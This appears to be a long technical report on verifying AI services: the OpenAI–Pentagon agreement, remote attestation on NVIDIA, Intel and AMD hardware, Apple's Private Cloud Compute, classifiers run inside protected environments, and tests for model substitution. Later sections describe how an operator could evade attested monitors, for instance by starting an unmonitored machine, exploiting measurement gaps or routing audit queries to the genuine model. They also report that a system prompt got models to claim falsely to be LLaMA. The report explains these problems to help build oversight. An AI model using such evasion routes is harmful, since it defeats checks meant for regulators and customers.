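The agreement gives OpenAI some control over how the Pentagon uses its models, but it gives the public no structural guarantee, because the two parties can change the terms together without defeating any hardware or leaving evidence that outsiders would see. People worried about surveillance cannot inspect the requests, the classifiers or the full contract, so they depend on OpenAI to notice a breach and be willing to lose the contract over it.

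The Pentagon gets no such guarantee from OpenAI either. It has only OpenAI's word about which filters are running. Remote attestation could supply evidence, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention it. Anthropic's arrangement protected the Pentagon better against sudden interference by the vendor, because the Pentagon had a fixed model that it could test in advance and that Anthropic could not switch off. Anthropic's lack of access also left it unable to enforce its two prohibitions.

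OpenAI restated its red lines in July and said it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A statute could bind both the company and the Pentagon, and they could not waive it by agreement. To enforce it, someone independent of both would need clearance to examine the classified system and authority to stop a forbidden use.

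## Protected hardware and remote attestation

The hospital knows as little about its operator's server as the Pentagon knows about OpenAI's filters. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's hardware protection, lists what an operator could do unnoticed: run the service without the protection while claiming to use it, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program that passes for the real one.

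Remote attestation gives the hospital a statement signed by the hardware, which is evidence against all of these. The hardware is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Without this isolation, an administrator could change the software immediately after the hardware signed the statement.

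### From the chip factory to the decryption key

NVIDIA burns a secret key into each of its H100 accelerators during manufacture. It publishes few details about the rest of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages. They concluded that only one security processor on the chip can read the key. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who checks the certificate relies on NVIDIA's signing key. That key is therefore the *root of trust*, which everyone must trust without checking and on which all later checks depend.

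When the chip starts, each piece of its built-in software checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece before running it. The chip then combines its secret with hashes of this software to produce the key that signs its reports. An H100 with different built-in software would therefore sign with a different key.

The main processor does something similar for the operator's software. A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into a protected environment. To cover several components with one value, systems commonly chain the hashes:

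mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here cₖ is the k-th component to load, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing any component or the loading order changes the final value. Software that loads later can extend the chain but can't restore an earlier value, so it can't erase the record that it was loaded.

The processor also generates a new encryption key for the protected environment, and the key never leaves the chip. The processor encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. An administrator who copies the machine's memory gets unreadable data.

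To check what software the server is running, the hospital's client, the program that sends the doctor's question, sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once. The hardware then signs a report containing the nonce and the measurement. Without a nonce, the operator could save a report from a server running the expected software, install different software and send the old report again. The security firm Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's AI service, which runs in TEEs, originally did not guarantee that reports were fresh, and rated the flaw as high in severity in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025).

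The client then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. An H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for its own software. The checking program also queries NVIDIA to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

If everything matches, somebody can release a secret to the machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works for a developer that wants to run its model on a stranger's hardware:

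1. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a program outside the operator's machine.
2. Software inside the protected environment asks the broker for the key and sends it the hardware's reports.
3. The broker passes the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with the approved measurements.
4. The broker sends the key only if they match, and the software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

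*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a way to protect the key manager's reply on an untrusted network. The protected software includes a temporary public key in its attestation report, and the key manager encrypts its reply with that key. The operator carries the reply across its network but cannot read it.

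### One changed line

The hospital can treat the doctor's question as the secret. Suppose the operator publishes its server code, and the hospital's engineers review it, build it themselves and obtain a measurement that begins 7c1e. They store this value in the client. A month later, one of the operator's engineers adds a line that writes each prompt to a file, and restarts the server.

| Check by the hospital's client | Approved server | Server with the added line |
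|---|---|---|
| Did a genuine chip sign the report? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the report contain today's nonce? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the measurement? | 7c1e… | b20f… |
| Is it the stored value? | Yes | No |
| Result | Client encrypts and sends the prompt | Client sends nothing |

The hardware works correctly in both columns. It signs an accurate report about the altered server, and the client refuses because of the report's contents.

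*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that applies this to a language model running on an Intel processor and an H100. The server creates a key pair at start-up and keeps the private key in protected memory. Its signed report includes a hash of the nonce and the server's public key. The client recomputes the hash and rejects the connection if it differs, which prevents the operator from passing off its own public key with a genuine report. Only the attested server can then decrypt the prompt, so the operator cannot read it by attesting one machine and routing the traffic to another.

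Some details of OpenPcc's client are less strict than the principle. It accepts a processor whose status is "OutOfDate", which means the machine lacks some of Intel's security updates. On the processor side, the client's description lists only one software measurement that it checks, which covers the firmware of the virtual machine (a software-defined computer running inside a physical one). Adding a line to the application would not change that measurement, so the client must also compare the measurements of the operating system and the application, as OpenPcc's security analysis assumes it does.

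The hospital must also control the client software. The operator supplies the chat page that the hospital's doctors use, and could supply one that skips the checks or shows a padlock even when the checks fail. The checks constrain the operator only if they run in software that the hospital installs itself, such as a browser extension or a small relay on its own network.

Building the server from its source code is just as important, because a measurement identifies a file but doesn't show what is in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a *reproducible build*, in which anybody who compiles the same source gets an identical file. If the operator merely announces a new measurement every few weeks and the client accepts it, an approved release could include the logging line. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not reproduce WhatsApp's image, which made independent review harder.

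### Intel, AMD and Amazon

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both protect a whole virtual machine. *PAL*M* (2026) points out that this lets an operator run an ordinary operating system and its existing programs without rewriting them. However, it also adds the operating system to the *trusted computing base*, which is every component whose failure would break the guarantee. Trail of Bits found a way for a malicious hypervisor to insert its own hardware-description tables into WhatsApp's protected machines.

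With TDX, the processor produces a report covering the virtual machine's image, the Intel module that manages protected machines, and any data the virtual machine supplies. AMD's report likewise binds the virtual machine's measurement to data chosen by the software running inside it. AMD also lets the virtual machine's owner commit in advance to the expected measurement.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are small isolated machines split off from a customer's larger one. An enclave can communicate only with its host, and Amazon designed the underlying system to give its own staff no access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders would have trouble verifying that claim, and that Amazon had the security firm NCC Group review it. Amazon builds the Nitro hardware, runs the data centre and signs the reports, so if the hospital wants protection from the data-centre owner, a Nitro report is weaker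 evidence than one from Intel or AMD. OpenPcc makes the same criticism of Apple's AI servers.

### Extending the protection to the accelerator

Large models run mainly on accelerators, so these need protection as well as the processor. NVIDIA introduced this protection in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell. The accelerator needs to work with a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, and the two agree on encryption keys when they start. The virtual machine encrypts the prompt and places it in ordinary shared memory, where the accelerator reads and decrypts it. The operator can see the shared memory but can't decrypt the prompt without the keys.

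The accelerator also blocks most direct requests from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading every position in the 16-megabyte area through which a host controls an H100. The share of positions that returned a non-zero value was 7.94% with protection off and 0.02% (1,042 positions) with it on. The researchers could not establish what all of these 1,042 positions do, and asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay open.

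Gu and colleagues also found that the processor and accelerator encrypt the contents of their control messages but leave much of the accompanying information readable. An operator could watch the progress of commands and possibly repeat, reorder or drop some, though this is much less serious than reading a prompt. They could not assess the path that NVIDIA's CUDA software uses to send computations to the chip, because the software is closed-source.

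Sources disagree about whether the accelerator encrypts its own memory. OpenPcc says the H100 does. *CloakLM* (2026) says Hopper and Blackwell chips only control access to the memory, because encryption would slow every calculation. Administrators can't access it in either case. The difference would matter if an attacker opened the chip package and probed the memory inside. NVIDIA doesn't claim its protection would stop this attack, and Gu and colleagues think the attack would probably destroy the chip.

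Large models need several accelerators. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so their traffic has to take a slower, encrypted route through the host. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links, and NVIDIA supports up to eight accelerators in one protected group.

### Why the two reports must be tied together

An operator could send the hospital's prompts to an unprotected accelerator and forward a report from a protected one in another room. The processor's and accelerator's reports would both be genuine, but the accelerator's would describe a chip that never handled the prompts.

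The usual remedy is to put one report inside the other. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which software in the protected virtual machine obtains the accelerator's report and places it in the user-data field of the processor's report. The processor then signs the combined report. The hospital has already checked the measurement of the software that collected the accelerator's report, so it has reason to believe that the report came from the accelerator in use.

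Sending both reports to the same checking service is a weaker arrangement. Intel's service, for example, collects independent evidence from the processor and the accelerator and checks each. A draft internet standard at the IETF defines a result that would let users on Microsoft's Azure cloud confirm that the processor, virtual machine and accelerators are cryptographically bound before releasing a secret.

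When the accelerator's report is nested inside the processor's, the whole check depends on the processor. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, attackers who physically extracted an Intel signing key could forge the outer report and attach a borrowed accelerator report, because NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine. Omitting the accelerator's report is even worse. WhatsApp's service at first had no security checks on its NVIDIA chips, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

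### The two designs in Anthropic's paper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected boundary. In the native design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The user's data could then stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, and the processor would forward it without being able to decrypt it. In the other design, which the H100 uses, the processor decrypts the data in its own TEE and re-encrypts it for the accelerator.

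The other design connects a protected processor to an accelerator that lacks these protections or has them turned off. The hardware or hypervisor lets only the processor's protected environment reach the accelerator. The operator can also treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected environment, though this adds an operating system to the parts that must not fail. This design works with a wider range of chips, but data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the design is "not airtight" and that some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, may succeed.

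In both designs, the protected program is a general loader that contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect its code. It receives encrypted weights, obtains the key and runs the model. One loader can serve many models, so its measurement does not by itself identify the weights. To support the hospital's second promise, that the named model version is the one answering, the loader would also have to check the hash of the weights and include the result in its evidence.

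The choice of key manager can undo much of this protection. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but its rule for releasing keys is a policy. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the rule, grant himself access and decrypt the weights without involving a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the key manager on the developer's own machine or inside the TEE, both of which take more engineering. Their paper sets out principles and does not describe what Anthropic runs, and OpenPcc notes that Anthropic has published no accompanying code or software images.

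### What the protection costs

In NVIDIA's own test of a Blackwell Ultra server, turning protection on reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. The test used patched software and answers of 1,024 tokens. NVIDIA's summary gives the result as "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, which leaves out the weaker results.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, looked for the cause of the slowdown. They measured only performance and did not test whether the protection holds. OpenPcc's figures come from a single H100 and are compared with an unprotected service that uses the same gateway, so they isolate the protection's effect on performance.

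| Source | Conditions (all with Intel TDX) | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor) | Blackwell Ultra; Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters; patched software | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s; MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters; tuned; 2,048-token answers | About 1.5% (four) or 3% (eight) less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200; Qwen3, 8 billion parameters; software as shipped | 34–39% less throughput |
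| OpenPcc | One H100; Llama 3, 8 billion parameters; 128-token answers | Median 3.8% less throughput after the first token; median 6.7% longer wait for that token |

The arithmetic on the chip runs at nearly full speed under protection, and almost all of the slowdown comes from communication. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to the accelerator took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. One common server program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, so protection added about 2.3 milliseconds, lengthening the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The loss of 34–39% had a related cause, since protection forced the software to wait for each token to come back before starting on the next. A patch removed the wait, and the slowdown on one accelerator fell to around 1%.

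A hospital might still face a higher overhead than the best figures suggest. On eight B200s, the overhead rose to about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long, and a doctor asking what dose to give wants a short answer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that, with protection on, the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so the operator may need to buy spare capacity.

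Attestation takes about two seconds in OpenPcc, but the client can reuse the result for five minutes. If N requests share one attestation, the average overhead per request is 2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds, or about 22 milliseconds for a hundred requests. The drawback is that a reused report may describe the server as it was up to five minutes earlier.

These overheads are tiny compared with those of methods that need no trusted chip. One such method splits a computation among several parties so that none of them sees the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a leading version at roughly five minutes per token for a model of 7 billion parameters. An answer of 130 tokens, around a hundred words, would take nearly 11 hours.

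### What a matching report establishes

When every check passes, the hospital knows that a chip of a certain make and model, with protection on and debugging off, loaded software with a certain hash. It also knows that this software holds the private key needed to read the prompt. Both conclusions assume that the chip maker is honest. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the maker knows the key that signs a processor's reports, or the secret used to derive it, so it could in principle sign a false report.

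Attestation does not establish that the software is trustworthy. If the hospital mistakenly approves the measurement of a server that records every prompt, that server will pass. Approved software can also have flaws. WhatsApp's servers loaded models from files in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain commands that run when a program opens the file. An attacker who could replace such a file might take control of a server even though its measured code matched the approved version.

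The measurement describes the software only as it was when loaded. If an attacker later takes control of the server by sending a message that exploits a bug, the measurement stays the same, and a new report with a new nonce will still match the expected value. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report recently, but the hardware doesn't measure the running program again.

The measurement may not cover everything that affects how the software runs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the service loaded configuration files after the hardware took its measurement. Those files could set variables that change how programs run, so an attacker could inject code without altering the value that phones checked. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them severe, and according to heise online, WhatsApp's owner Meta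 fixed most of the critical ones before launch. Trail of Bits concluded that a TEE should never trust data from outside its measurement.

Finally, software can turn out to be unsafe after the hospital has approved its measurement. If the operator fixes a serious bug in version 15 of its server, version 14 still produces a valid report with a measurement the hospital once accepted. An attacker who controls the host can run version 14 again and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of this attack on key managers, and it works equally well against the hospital's client. The engineers therefore have to delete version 14's measurement from the client as soon as they learn of the bug, even if doctors lose the service until the operator has upgraded every machine.

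## AI services built so that their operator cannot read requests

In 2024 Apple built remote attestation into a consumer service. An iPhone or Mac answers simple requests with its own small models and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a fleet of servers Apple designed for the purpose. Apple promises that nobody except the user can read those requests, not even staff with administrator access.

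End-to-end encryption keeps iMessage texts unreadable on Apple's servers, but it can't do the same for requests to an AI model, because the model has to process the unencrypted text. Apple therefore lets the servers decrypt requests and tries to leave itself no way to look at them. The design is also meant to prevent accidental exposure, as well as attacks. For example, an update might add a log that captures user data, or an administrator backing up a server during an outage might copy somebody's request.

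### Apple's five requirements

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical announcement of June 2024, the company set five requirements:

1. *Stateless computation*: the servers use a request only to answer it, and keep nothing afterwards.
2. *Enforceable guarantees*: technical mechanisms enforce the privacy promises, which must not depend on outside components that Apple cannot constrain and analyse.
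3. *No privileged runtime access*: staff have no interface that bypasses the protections, even in an emergency.
4. *Non-targetability*: an attacker cannot go after one user's data without attacking the whole system.
5. *Verifiable transparency*: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

Suppose a doctor asks her iPhone to summarise a long email about a patient, a task too hard for the phone. The phone receives a list of available PCC servers, checks their attestations, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can decrypt it. The request goes through a *load balancer*, which distributes traffic among the servers but, unlike PayPal's gateway, has no key to decrypt it.

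A PCC server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add code while it is running. Apple also left out the usual administrators' tools, including a debugger and a *remote shell*, the program through which an engineer types commands on a distant machine. The server has no general logging system either, so only log entries and performance figures that Apple specified in advance can leave it. Engineers have to diagnose any faults from those.

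The software deletes each request after answering it and periodically replaces the areas of memory that handled user data. Both steps work only if the software is correct. Restarting the server gives a stronger guarantee. The Secure Enclave, a security processor that Apple also puts in iPhones, creates a new random encryption key for the server's storage at every restart and never saves it. Data written to the disk before the restart then becomes unreadable, even if a bug put it there.

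Apple assumed that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into a few servers. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine, and checks it again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple also tries to prevent an attacker from sending a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The phone proves it is authorised by using a single-use credential based on a *blind signature*, in which the signer signs a value without seeing it and so cannot later tell whose it was. The load balancer therefore has no information that would identify a particular person's requests.

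The phone also encrypts each request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it. Suppose, using invented figures, that PCC had 1,000 servers, the phone encrypted each request for ten of them chosen at random, and an attacker controlled one server. That server could decrypt one request in a hundred. Somebody who made a hundred requests would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of exposing at least one, but the attacker could not choose the person or the request.

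For the fifth requirement, Apple enters the measurement of every release in a *transparency log*, a public record that Apple can add to but cannot remove entries from unnoticed. The phone sends data only to servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, and researchers might discover a leak only after it had exposed patients' records.

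An ordinary user can see less than a researcher, but can export a report of the requests their iPhone has sent to PCC. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* explains how to do this.

### Trail of Bits' criticism and Apple's response

In *PCC*, written in the week of the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits called the design excellent by the standards of conventional security but had several doubts. Researchers could review only what Apple, a notoriously secretive company, released. Apple effectively owned the attestation keys, which limited what attestation could guarantee to users. Its graphics processors had also been tested less in AI work than NVIDIA's. Trail of Bits had recently found a flaw that let somebody sharing a processor with a victim read a language model's output, and it affected Apple's M2 chips but not NVIDIA's.

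Trail of Bits also pointed out that Apple can strip identifying details from the information that accompanies a request, but not from the request itself. An attacker who happens to read one of the doctor's requests may find her patient's name in it.

In October 2024, Apple responded to the complaint about secrecy. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide and a Virtual Research Environment, in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run the PCC software, change it and look for faults. Apple also released the source code of some components under a restrictive licence. One is the program that filters what servers may log, so outsiders can now check part of the promise about logs. Apple offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

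A researcher at the security company Sentry later used the research environment to find a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the researcher's test redirected some of the server's operational data to an outside machine, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the entry in the public register of software flaws, records that an attacker with a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information, and that Apple had fixed the problem. The case is good evidence that outside inspection finds real faults. Attestation alone would not have revealed this one, because the faulty program was the one Apple had approved.

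Trail of Bits' remaining doubts concerned machine learning. If Apple ever trained models on PCC, the weights would retain traces of users' data, and the computation could no longer be stateless. Apple's first requirement, taken literally, rules this out, since the servers may use a request only to answer it. The other doubt has no easy answer. Engineers normally monitor a model for *distribution drift*, in which users' requests gradually diverge from the training data and the model performs worse, but Apple's engineers might not notice it with so few logs.

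### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to computers it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple had built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini family and that the most demanding tasks would run on NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres. Apple kept all five requirements but had to meet them with other companies' hardware: Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's confidential computing, and Google's Titan chip. Titan helps establish that a machine has started with the right software, according to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

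Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. With a single root of trust, one extracted signing key, such as Intel's, could be enough to forge an attestation report. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break Apple's chain of checks. This depends on the two roots failing independently, but someone with tools and time inside the data centre may be able to attack both chips in the same machine.

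Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, and nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The ledger is meant to guard against supply-chain tampering. A machine that Apple never approved should be missing from it, even if the machine's chips can sign valid reports.

These changes partly address two of Trail of Bits' objections. The chips that sign the reports in Google's servers come from other companies, and the accelerators come from NVIDIA. But Apple alone still decides which software its phones will trust.

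The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple repeated its old promise although the new servers do not use its Secure Enclave. The post adds that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source code is what runs. That is correct, but Apple also promises to publish the compiled programs for these servers, and researchers can compare those with the measurements in the log to confirm which program is running. They must still study the program in compiled form, which takes far longer than reading the source.

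Apple announced that the new servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview period. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported on 6 July that some apps in iOS 26, the iPhone software then in general use, were already sending users' requests to these servers, with a pop-up asking for permission. Users who agreed that week could not have known which protections were in place, because Apple had not listed the ones that would arrive late.

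It is unclear whether Apple completed this phase. The new Siri began its public beta in September. In November, Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) described Apple's most capable cloud model as running in Google Cloud under an extension of PCC's protections, but did not address whether the full set was in place. Apple had promised to update its security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policy documents, captured the guide's contents page on 14 August and had recorded no change to it by 21 October. None of the chapter titles includes the words "Google Cloud". This is weak evidence that the documentation was late, and even weaker evidence about the protections themselves.

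The same contents page shows that PCC has become more complex since 2024. ConductAtlas lists a chapter on an agent that holds conversations and uses tools, with "bounded cross-request state". Apple originally promised to delete a user's data after sending the response. An agent that remembers the previous question has to keep some data for the next one, so the promise now depends partly on how Apple sets those bounds. Another chapter covers *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method of fetching a record from an outside server without revealing which record. It would let a doctor's assistant look up a drug without the database's owner learning which one.

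### Meta, Google and Cohere

Other companies have built services on the same pattern. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes their shared aim as proving that the company cannot see user data, rather than persuading users that it will not collect any. Meta's version is Private Processing, the WhatsApp service that Trail of Bits audited. Outsiders could not reproduce its software image.

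Google promises that its Private AI Compute makes user data available only to the user. Gloria Z notes that Google's design, like Apple's, extends the protected environment to the accelerators. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, so a TPU's report is weaker evidence that Google cannot read requests than a report from an independent chip maker would be.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells to businesses, offers Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. On 16 September 2026 it added a version, at no extra charge, that runs on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA accelerators, all in protected mode. Cohere promises that neither it, the cloud provider nor whoever operates the machines can read a customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*).

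Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report. Intel's attestation service holds the approved measurements and can confirm that a machine matched them when it started. Kerner found it unclear whether this check happens once at start-up or for every request. The timing matters because a customer who first sees a report when the answer arrives has already sent the prompt.

The larger gap is that, as of September, Cohere had not published the code that serves its models, though it planned to. Until it does, a customer can confirm that a server runs the version Cohere approved, but independent auditors cannot read the code to see whether that version keeps logs. Apple's users are better off because researchers can run and examine PCC's software.

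### A private answer can still be wrong

All these designs restrict what the operator does with a request, but they don't restrict the model's replies. A PCC server could recommend ten times the right dose of an antibiotic while running approved software, deleting the question afterwards and showing the exchange to nobody. For the hospital, such a service would strongly support the promise that nobody stores prompts, but it would support the promise about maximum doses only if the dose filter were part of the attested software.

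Apple's own checks have the same scope. Its table of rewards for researchers includes leaks of user data and ways of running unapproved code, but not harmful answers. In Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), the accountants Ernst & Young examine how Apple prepared and protected the servers in the year to April 2026. Apple tells readers of these audits that the auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

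### Watching for misuse without reading requests

To catch people misusing a model, operators usually rely on the text of requests, the accounts that sent them and each account's past requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) hides all of this from the company's staff, so someone who wants help making a poison gets the same confidentiality as a doctor.

Keeping requests for review makes misuse easier to investigate, but it can cost the operator business. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. NVIDIA moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

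Apple has given up some confidentiality in another product, its iCloud storage. From iOS 27.3, expected in December, it will check files and photos for harmful content if users share them through a link open to anyone. Business Today's *Apple can check your shared iCloud photos and files for harmful content* reports that such items no longer have end-to-end encryption, even for users who have turned on Apple's strongest protection. Apple has not explained how the checks will work or what counts as harmful.

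Gloria Z, writing on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not on its behalf, proposes monitoring requests inside the protected environment. The operator would build a safety classifier into the attested software, so every request would have to pass through it. Flagged text would go to a second protected system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules. For example, if somebody asked how to make a nerve agent, the classifier might flag the request and the second system might refuse it. The operator would see only that the day's count of refusals had risen by one. An auditor would examine the software and its attestation but not the conversations.

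The proposal would also limit the monitoring itself. To make the classifier start reporting questions about abortion, for example, the operator would need a new release with a different measurement, and researchers could find the change if the operator published its releases as Apple does. A company that stores ordinary logs can start searching them for a new topic without telling anybody.

Gloria Z's most serious objection to the idea is that attestation covers one protected virtual machine, while the computer underneath can run others. An operator could start a second one with a different model or no monitor, and the first would have no way to detect it. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, diverting 1% of the capacity would supply 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the operator would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty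 proposed by MIRI, in about 116 days.

This objection is decisive if the operator is the suspect, as it would be under a treaty, and nobody is measuring the rest of the data centre. It matters much less if the operator wants to catch misuse by its customers, because the operator then has no reason to start an unmonitored machine and the customers cannot start one.

In both cases, an attacker could use a gap in the measurement, like those the auditors found at WhatsApp, to turn off the classifier unnoticed. The measured software can also include a program that never runs. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, deals with this by including the configuration in the measurement and running a start-up program that enforces it. Careful engineering can probably close most such gaps.

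This design still has to rely on chip makers, who could sign a valid report for a monitor that isn't running. Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust would make forgery harder, but Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies, and a rival government might not regard them as independent of one another.

Trail of Bits' point about drift suggests another difficulty. If people find a new way to phrase dangerous requests, the classifier will miss them, and the few logs that leave the server may not show the change. The operator cannot read the missed requests to improve the classifier. It could test the classifier on its own examples, but those would include only the tricks its staff had thought of. Publishing the classifier so that users can see what it reports would also give attackers a copy to test their requests on.

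Some misuse is visible only across many requests, each harmless by itself. To detect it, the monitor would need a record of past requests and a way to link new ones to the same person. Apple deliberately removed both. A design could keep an encrypted history that only the monitor could read, but the server would then hold the collection of personal data that a stateless design is meant to avoid, and one flaw could expose months of it.

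When the customer is a business, it could monitor its own users. A hospital, for example, may already keep records of what its doctors do with patients' data, so it could also log their questions on its own network and check them for misuse, without the operator being able to read them. The operator would have to trust the hospital to do this properly. Someone using an assistant on a personal phone has no employer to do this monitoring, so consumer services have to monitor requests inside the protected environment or go without monitoring.

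## Proving which model and which safety filter produced an answer

Even if nobody at the operator can read the doctor's question, the hospital doesn't know what produced the answer. Its contract names a model version and a dose filter, but the operator could save money by using a cheaper model, or save time by skipping the filter, and the answers might look much the same. A signed receipt from the operator would add little because, as Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next*, it comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

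### Guessing the model from its answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer can detect from outside that a provider has substituted a different model. The provider might use a smaller model or, less noticeably, a *quantized* copy of the right one, which stores its weights less precisely. It might use the substitute for only some answers, or recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

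Most of the methods failed on quantized copies:

- *Style.* The researchers trained classifiers to tell a model's text from its quantized copy's. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than tossing a coin. Earlier work with the same set-up had reached about 98% for unrelated models and 80% for larger and smaller models of one family.
- *Asking the model.* Models usually gave their family and developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling other models that they were Meta's LLaMA made many of them say so.
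- *Exam scores.* Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.
- *Exact comparison.* With random word choice switched off, the same model should give the same text everywhere. Across 100 questions, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, because hardware and software round numbers differently.
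- *Statistical comparison.* One test compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy. For the smaller models, it detected the quantized copy less than 20% of the time. It did better on a larger model, but if only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is also how often the test accuses an honest provider.

Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, gave a stronger signal. Some services return them with the text. They change noticeably when the model's weights change, but the customer needs a copy of the model to compare them with. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed returned no log probabilities, and a provider that does return them can stop at any time.

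Outside testing has since become cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit resellers by repeatedly asking for a simple choice, such as a random letter or number. Models differ in which answers they pick most often, so the auditor compares the reseller's pattern of choices with one from an endpoint known to run the right model. An audit used five such questions and 250 requests, and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models the researchers priced. The method had high detection rates across all 240 possible swaps among 16 models.

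The hospital would have trouble using this test. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings can make a service fail even when it runs the right model, and for some models minor changes were enough. The operator's own system prompt might therefore make an honest service look dishonest. The test is a good way to catch a careless reseller, but a dishonest operator that knows about it could notice somebody asking for a random letter fifty times and send those requests to the genuine model.

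### Attesting the weights

Remote attestation can give the hospital evidence that does not depend on the style of the answers, provided that the attested software also checks the hash of the weights, as in the server program that Cai and colleagues describe. If the developer publishes the hash of the version named in the contract, the hospital can confirm that the server loaded that file. A quantized copy has a different hash, so this method catches the substitution that most of the outside tests missed. If the developer does not publish the hash, the hospital can tell from an unchanged hash that the model is the same as before, but not that it is the version named in the contract.

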